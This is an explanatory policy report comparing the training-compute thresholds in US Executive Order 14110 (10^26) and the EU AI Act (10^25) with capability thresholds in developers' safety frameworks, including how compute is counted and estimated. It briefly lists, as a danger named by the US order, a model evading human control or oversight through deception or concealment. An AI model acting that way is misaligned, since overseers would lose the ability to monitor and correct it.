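# Training-compute thresholds in law and capability thresholds in AI developers' early safety frameworks

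## What do a compute threshold and a capability threshold measure?

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as materially helping a novice to make a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Both came into use in 2023 and 2024, when governments and AI developers first wrote detailed rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The US executive order of October 2023 set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act set one of 10^25. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead used capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are policies for testing models for dangerous abilities and choosing safeguards based on the results.

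### Counting operations

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer runs examples through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The computer does this through arithmetic, and each arithmetic step is called an operation. Engineers usually write this as FLOP, short for "floating-point operation". Floating-point is the number format that most training uses. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

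"Compute" can also mean the chips themselves or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, the speed of a processor in operations per second. A total number of operations differs from a speed as the distance a car has travelled differs from its speedometer reading, a comparison that the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also uses. The distinction matters for reading the law because the US order had a separate reporting duty for computing clusters that depended on operations per second.

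*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 x 10^20 in a week of continuous work. At full rated speed, about a thousand such chips would take a year to perform 10^25 operations, and about ten thousand would take a year to perform 10^26. In practice, chips do not sustain that speed throughout.

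Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, estimates that training GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, took about 2 x 10^25 operations. That is twice the European threshold and about a fifth of the American one. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 x 10^26 operations for Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26, so no model in that data had crossed the American threshold when the order appeared.

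These are outsiders' estimates, and a developer knows its own model's total training compute far more precisely. Epoch AI calculated the GPT-4 figure from the hardware and the length of the run, and labels it low-precision. When a developer discloses too little for that calculation, Epoch AI infers the total from the model's test scores. It tried this method on models with known totals, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

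### What more compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its error on text that it did not meet in training is its test loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that this loss falls in a regular way as developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, provided that none of the three lags far behind the others. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. In a common form, with C for compute, the law reads:

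L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that α is small in many language-model experiments, so multiplying compute by a large factor reduces loss only modestly. For example, if α is 0.05, increasing compute from 10^25 to 10^26 operations removes about 11 per cent of the loss above L∞. Developers value the regularity more than the size of the gain because it lets them forecast the result of an expensive run before they pay for it. The law is a fit to past data over a limited range and is not guaranteed to continue.

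Particular abilities are much harder to forecast than the loss. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, used three-digit addition as an example. Versions of GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, with fewer than 6 billion parameters had an accuracy below 1 per cent. Accuracy was 8 per cent with 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent with 175 billion. They compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day. The loss is similarly an average over many tasks, and any single task is a tiny part of it.

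Researchers disagree about how real such jumps are. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of them come from all-or-nothing scoring, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 6 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit, that rises to 66 per cent. Steady improvement on individual digits then looks like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) counters that the jumps persist on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, whatever the metric.

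The critique offers limited reassurance for a safety rule, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues this with the example of a mathematics problem, where an answer is right or wrong. A smoother measure might give earlier warning, but somebody has to find the right one for each dangerous ability, which Heim and Koessler consider a hard problem in itself.

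### Why equal totals can give unequal models

Training methods improve, so the same amount of compute can produce a more capable model each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tracks this gain in algorithmic efficiency as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Estimates of that fall range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). At the low end, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3 x 10^25 a year later; at the high end, it would take under 2 x 10^24, well below both legal thresholds. The fall is hard to estimate partly because some improvements help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations of that kind. Anthropic's policy tried to account for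 better methods by counting "effective compute", an adjusted total.

Developers pre-train a base model on broad data in a long first stage, then refine it in post-training with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such refinements can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as many operations as pre-training.

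Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time it answers. Reasoning systems use more of it because they work through a problem in written intermediate steps, which often gives better results. A count of training operations leaves out inference compute, and this omission has become more serious because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute.

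### Testing for a dangerous ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For example, to find out whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer could recruit people without laboratory training and give them all the same planning task, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts. Half would use only the internet, and the other half would also use the model. Specialists would then grade the plans without knowing who had used the model. The difference between the two groups' grades measures how much the model helps. Cheaper tests ask the model questions directly and compare its answers with those of experts.

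The result of a capability test depends a lot on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. A model may fail with a clumsy prompt but succeed with a better one, with a search tool, or after some fine-tuning. Without elicitation, a low score shows little about the model's limits. The developer also has to choose, preferably in advance, what score counts as having the ability. Counting training operations requires no comparable judgement, although people can still disagree about which stages of training to include.

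### From operations to harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, provides the standard definitions. It defines a threshold as a value, set in advance, above which additional safety measures are needed, and distinguishes three kinds of threshold by what they measure.

- A compute threshold is a quantity of training compute.
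- A capability threshold is a model capability at which additional safety measures become necessary.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable level of estimated risk, which they define by the likelihood and the severity of harm.

Older industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of economic damage. As of mid-2024, Koessler and colleagues found no AI company that appeared to have a clear risk threshold. OpenAI used the phrase "risk thresholds" for its own thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues class them as capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by what a model can do, without specifying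 a likelihood or severity of harm.

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the errors add up. If training a model took 2 x 10^26 operations, its developer can forecast the loss rather well from that total and knowledge of the methods. The loss roughly indicates the model's general ability, but not whether it can guide a novice through producing a pathogen. Even if an evaluation shows that it can, whether anyone comes to harm depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what skills and materials they have, whether safeguards stop them, and how well society is prepared for an attack. The same knowledge might also help chemists develop medicines.

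A compute threshold is therefore furthest from the harm that the rule is meant to prevent, and a capability threshold is one step away from it. Measures closer to the harm are harder to make. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, but evaluating a capability requires a working model and skilled testers, and Koessler and colleagues call existing estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable". For these reasons, they treat compute thresholds as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards.

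Choosing a capability threshold involves judging how much risk is acceptable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that these thresholds can contain a tolerance for risk without stating it. For example, a developer that requires stronger safeguards only when a model can help a trained biologist, and not when it can help a novice, has made a judgment about how much danger to accept, even if it never states a probability.

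### The sequence of events, 2023 to 2024

The first widely publicised threshold of the period compared new models with existing ones, rather than counting operations or describing an ability. On 21 July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The "Scope" section of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as the models for comparison.

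The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) concluded that the commitments would not cover a new system no more capable than GPT-4. The commitments also gave no measure of "more powerful", so each company had to judge for itself whether its next model qualified. They listed dangerous abilities to test for: help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and a model's capacity to copy itself. But they set no level of these abilities at which a company would have to do more. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which also noted that an executive order was in preparation.

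Anthropic published its policy a week later, and by August 2024 the other two developers' frameworks and both legal compute thresholds had followed. President Trump revoked the US order on 20 January 2025.

| Date | Event | What triggers the extra duties |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | Comparison with existing models |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Capabilities |
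| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Training compute above 10^26 operations |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators reach a political deal on the AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Capabilities |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Capabilities |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Training compute above 10^25 operations |

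## What did the US order and the EU AI Act count, and what followed above the line?

Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act both defined the models of concern by capability and used training compute to identify them, but the consequences of exceeding the threshold were very different. In the United States, a company with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations had to report to the federal government. In the European Union, a model trained using more than 10^25 operations counts as a "model with systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that it should not. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

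### The danger that the US order described

President Biden's order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) of the text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), applied the term to models that had learned from broad data, generally without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters and suited a wide range of uses. Such a model also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model that someone could easily modify to reach that level qualified too. The order gave three examples of dangerous performance:

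- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment

Safeguards did not exempt a model from this definition. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen was still a dual-use foundation model even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

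Section 3(k) therefore contained a capability threshold, much like those in the developers' frameworks. But it set no test or pass mark, so experts could disagree about whether a model "substantially" helped a novice.

Section 4.2(b) supplied numbers that a company could check. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting other departments, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to:

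- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 such operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

Biological sequence data are strings of letters that represent molecules such as DNA and proteins. The compute threshold for models trained mainly on such data was a thousand times lower than the general one. It could cover a model with far fewer than the "tens of billions of parameters" in section 3(k), because the interim conditions applied to "any model" above the thresholds. While those conditions applied, developers did not have to report a model below the thresholds, however dangerous its abilities.

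The order counted both floating-point operations and integer operations, which use whole numbers, so a company could not get below the threshold by switching number formats for training.

The condition for clusters is a computing speed. Reaching it would take about 320,000 A100 chips or about 100,000 of the later H100s, which the European Commission rates at 989 trillion operations per second each. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. At half that speed, it would take a little over three weeks.

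### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required companies to report on an ongoing basis, and it covered companies that intended to develop such a model as well as those already doing so. They had to report on:

- current and planned training, including how they protected the process against sophisticated attackers
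- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response to them

Weights are the parameters of a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Red-teaming means attacking a system, or trying to misuse it, to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

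Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Section 4.2(c) told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Here too the order described a capability and used a count as a temporary substitute, in this case more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the conditions above.

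The reports required by section 4.2 gave the government information, but any further action would have needed another legal basis. The section did not ban or license any model, and it set no level of danger at which a company had to stop. A company could have reported that its new model helped novices with biological weapons, then released the model the next day without violating section 4.2.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets out a different way to identify advanced models. It calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Developers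 do not have to submit these models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages companies to give the government access 30 days before public release and that it explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance.

### How the AI Act classifies a model

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks competently and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough test for these models. A model passes if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. This figure is unrelated to the American threshold of 10^23 for biological models. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24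 operations passes the rough test but still doesn't count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe.

Models with systemic risk are a subset of that class. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, a model falls into this group if suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

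Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. As of the July 2025 guidelines, the Commission had not specified the other tools and benchmarks for judging a model. Until it does, a developer must notify the Commission only if a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations or the developer makes a large modification to a model already in the group.

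The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". This is right about the definition, though in practice models are sorted mostly by compute. The US order described particular dangers, so a model that could help a novice build a weapon in 2024 would still meet that description in 2027. The European definition depends on how a model compares with its rivals, so a model can stop meeting it as better ones appear, even though its own abilities have not changed. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that it does not read "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level.

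The 10^25 threshold, however, stays fixed until the Commission changes it. As developers train larger models, more of them pass the threshold without being anywhere near the most advanced, so the presumption becomes a less reliable test of whether a model meets the definition. To correct for this, the Act lets a developer contest the classification of a single model and lets the Commission change the threshold for everyone.

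The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. The criteria are in Annex XIII, and *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives examples:

- the quality or size of the training data
- the number of business users and end users
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its level of autonomy and scalability
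- the tools it has access to

Some of these criteria concern a model's reach more than its ability. A model with modest abilities but a very large number of users might qualify, and a count of training operations doesn't measure how many people use a model. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of expert advisers.

### Notification and rebuttal

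*Article 52*, published on the European Commission's website, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Because companies allocate computing power long before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin then. If it is lower, the developer must keep monitoring the total, because later training may push it above that threshold.

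The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 x 10^25, and explain how the developer reached it. The developer may attach arguments that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 x 10^25 operations in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used nearly forty times as much a year earlier. The company could submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them, to show that its model is well behind the leaders. The Commission would consider those scores and the small margin by which the total exceeds the line.

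The Commission would not accept the argument that a company's safeguards make its model safe. It considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the safeguards help the developer manage. The US order treated safeguards the same way.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the group. A developer whose model entered the group by designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models in the group.

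### Duties and enforcement

The Act puts its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company may be based anywhere. *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, lists four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
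- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union
- document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

These duties are in addition to those of every provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the general duties, unless the model presents systemic risk. A provider may use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies.

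Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not specify a result at which they must withhold one. It also requires them to mitigate risks, whereas section 4.2 of the US order imposed no such obligation about the model itself. Once a model crosses the EU threshold, its provider must keep assessing it for as long as the model exists.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them in the first year. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according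 to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

The Commission has started by requesting information from companies. It sent the requests in late August 2026, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, some of which are Chinese. A request does not imply that a company has broken the rules.

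### Pressure to change the number

Under Article 51(3), the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or hardware have improved. It would do so by a delegated act, which lets it change certain details of a law without new legislation. The Commission could also add further thresholds, according to its published answers to questions about the Act.

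Governments and experts have pressed the Commission to act. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note then listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026 and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

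The official text of the AI Act, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The Omnibus had amended the Act by then but did not change this number.

### What counts towards the European total

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts toward the threshold the compute used for all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (computer-made training examples). Inference compute does not count.

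The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give more detail on what to count. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Counts towards the total | Does not need to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
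| Generating private synthetic data, including examples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Training a parent model used for distillation |
| Any other compute that directly updates the parameters | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |

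If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed the full set to find those 10.

The exclusion for distillation matters most for safety. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". If the parent took 5 x 10^25 operations to train and the student took 3 x 10^24, the student's total can stay below the line even though much of its ability comes from the parent's training. The developer must still count the compute used to generate any private examples for the student, but that may be small compared with the compute used to train the parent. The Commission can designate such a student, but it must itself justify doing so.

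Providers may choose how to estimate the total, so long as they believe the result to be accurate within 30 per cent. A developer that honestly estimates 8 x 10^24 operations could therefore have a true total of 1.04 x 10^25, just above the line. One permitted method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute (C) is the number of chips (N) multiplied by the duration in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the share of that speed actually achieved (U). One of the Commission's examples took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of one half, that comes to about 6.6 x 10^23 operations.

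### Models that someone modifies later

When a provider continues to train its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, from the start of the large pre-training run to the end of its use, so every further round of training adds to the total. A model released at 9 x 10^24 operations would exceed the threshold if the provider later used another 2 x 10^24 to train it further.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of a significant change. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 instead. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take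 on the duties for systemic risk.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at about 1 per cent of pre-training compute, which is a thirtieth of what the rule requires. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, which may greatly increase the risk of misuse while adding little to the count of operations. The one-third mark is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a smaller modification was significant.

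### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and let anyone download its weights. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a language model divides text. For a model of this type, the Commission accepts an approximation that comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

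C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the computer runs the token through the model to get a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In the backward pass, it works out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more per parameter.

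For Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This total is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. An error of 30 per cent would put it between 2.7 x 10^25 and 4.9 x 10^25, still between the two thresholds. Adding the usual 1 per cent for fine-tuning would not change that. With the same number of parameters, Meta's model would have passed the European threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion.

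The approximation suits "dense" models such as this one, which use every parameter to process every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, multiplying by all of them would overestimate the total.

The US order was in force when Meta released the model, but training took fewer than 10^26 operations, so Meta did not have to report it under section 4.2(b). The AI Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, though Meta could argue that a model from 2024 is no longer among the most advanced. Because the model came out before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply, and the open release of the weights does not exempt it. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, another company that fine-tuned the model would become a provider only after using about 1.3 x 10^25 operations of its own, which is more than the threshold at which the Act presumes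 that a new model has high-impact capabilities.

### The two thresholds compared

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Integer or floating-point operations used in training | Floating-point operations used in training |
| Number | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^25 |
| Legal effect | Duty to report | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk |
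| Duties | Reports on training, weight security and red-team results | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Means of rebuttal | None in section 4.2 | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| Means of change | New technical conditions from the Commerce Department | Delegated act of the Commission |
| Status | Revoked on 20 January 2025 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

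## Why did regulators choose training compute, and why 10^26 and 10^25?

Much of the case for compute thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before there is a model to test. The specific numbers are less well justified. Neither the US order nor the AI Act explains how its drafters chose its figure, and the best clues are the proposals that circulated in 2023.

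Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is useful to regulators because it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, is known early, can be checked by outsiders and rises with a developer's resources. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) adds an argument about dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but all these arguments depend on conditions that may not last.

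### A sign of general ability

Compute correlates only loosely with danger, but a loose correlation is enough for a threshold. A regulator can leave models trained with a hundredth of the leaders' compute alone if it believes they are very unlikely to match the leaders' models, even if doubling compute doesn't double the danger. Anderljung and colleagues expect any definition to cover some harmless models, so they want clear exemptions, set in advance, for models with no reasonable probability of being dangerous.

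Heim and Koessler also argue that a more capable model attracts more users, who rely on it more heavily, so a fault such as biased output harms more people. They concede that more capable models may also be more accurate and harder to trick, and that there is no data on which effect is larger.

The argument depends on the scaling laws continuing to hold and on most of a model's ability coming from the training that the law counts. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues reported that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, though they still considered compute the best available proxy before deployment.

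The argument also fits general-purpose models much better than specialised ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, reports that when researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. A threshold low enough to catch these tools would cover many developers.

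To address this, the US order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models, but that threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer could mix every known protein sequence into a larger body of other text, stay below 10^26 and have nothing to report.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent. A developer that uses less compute to stay below it, without changing its methods, ends up with a weaker model. If the threshold were a benchmark score instead, the developer might be able to lower the score while keeping most of the model's ability.

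This holds only if the total includes everything that makes the product capable. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article by Harned for the law firm Fenwick, describes an experiment that combined six openly available models. Each could draw on the others' answers, and together they beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test that estimates which chat answers people would prefer. The result is little evidence of dangerous abilities, but it is unclear how a law that counts operations one model at a time would treat such a combination.

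### An estimate before training

Anderljung and colleagues want developers to know before training a model whether the law will cover it. Under a capability threshold, a company may spend tens of millions of dollars on training before it learns which duties it has, whereas a compute threshold lets it budget for those duties in advance. One of the AI Act's recitals gives the same reason.

Some precautions are also of little use if taken late. Thieves can copy a model's weights before the developer has finished testing the model or released it. A developer that knows its planned run will exceed 10^26 operations can secure its computers before there are any weights to steal.

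This advantage is greatest when a developer commits most of its compute to a single planned run. A developer that adds several large rounds of later training may not know the final total when it starts. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, whereas the EU counts later training too. They argued that the scaling laws describe pre-training compute, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that repeated measurement would be impractical. Their second reason has weakened as developers have put more compute into post-training.

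### A number that outsiders can check

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, or one chip running for one hour. An inspector who knows the type of chip can use the bill to estimate the number of operations without seeing the model's design or data. For example, an H100 running at half its rated speed performs about 1.8 x 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or 26,000 chips running for 90 days. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 2,600 chips for the same period.

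Checking a claim about a model's capability is harder than checking one about its training compute. Inspectors need access to the model and people who can test it, and two competent teams may reach different conclusions.

The billing check works only if another company holds the records. A developer that trains in its own data centre receives no bill for the computing, and one that rents computing may split a run among several providers or move it to another country. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals to monitor use below the threshold so that regulators can spot split runs. Regulators also cannot tell from chip-hours alone whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.

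Erben, Negele and colleagues distinguish checking the compute total a developer has declared from finding a run that nobody has declared. A regulator can check a declared total by comparing an estimate based on the hardware with one based on the model's size and data. Finding an undeclared run requires other means, such as monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. The US order's separate reporting duty for large clusters would have helped the government find undeclared runs, since it showed where a very large run could take place.

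### The cost of a large run

Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold should spare universities and small companies. Harned reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its director of policy, roughly estimated the cost of training at $7 million to $10 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million to $100 million for 10^26. Heim and Koessler give $7 million and $70 million, the bottom of Clark's ranges.

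Pricing the chip-hours above gives a similar result. Heim and Koessler assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. At that price, 5.6 million chip-hours cost about $10 million and 56 million cost about $100 million. To reach the lower figures, a developer would have to use more than 70 per cent of each chip's rated speed or pay less than $1.80 an hour.

These sums cover only the final run, not staff, experiments or failed attempts. At Clark's rates, GPT-4's estimated 2 x 10^25 operations would have cost $14 million to $20 million, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developing the model cost "much more" than $100 million. The comparison is rough because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on earlier chips at earlier prices. Still, it suggests that a company able to pass the European threshold probably has a budget well above the price of the run and can afford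 some testing and paperwork.

By Clark's estimates, only companies that could spend close to $100 million on one training run could reach the American threshold in 2024. A well-funded start-up could reach the European threshold. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that had officially been reported above 10^25, and it came from a start-up, Inflection. A university laboratory would have struggled to reach either threshold.

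The protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that pace continued after 2024, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $4 million to $5 million by late 2026.

California's legislature tried to fix this by adding a minimum training cost. Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. By Clark's estimate, a model slightly above 10^26 could have been exempt, and as compute prices fell, larger models would have become exempt too. A cost condition keeps small developers out of the rule, but it also exempts dangerous models trained cheaply.

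### Dangers that nobody has tested for

A general-purpose model can attempt a vast range of tasks. Testers can try only some of them, and users keep finding new behaviors after release. Anderljung and colleagues call this "the Unexpected Capabilities Problem". For example, users discovered that many models do much better when asked to reason step by step. Years after OpenAI first released GPT-3, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

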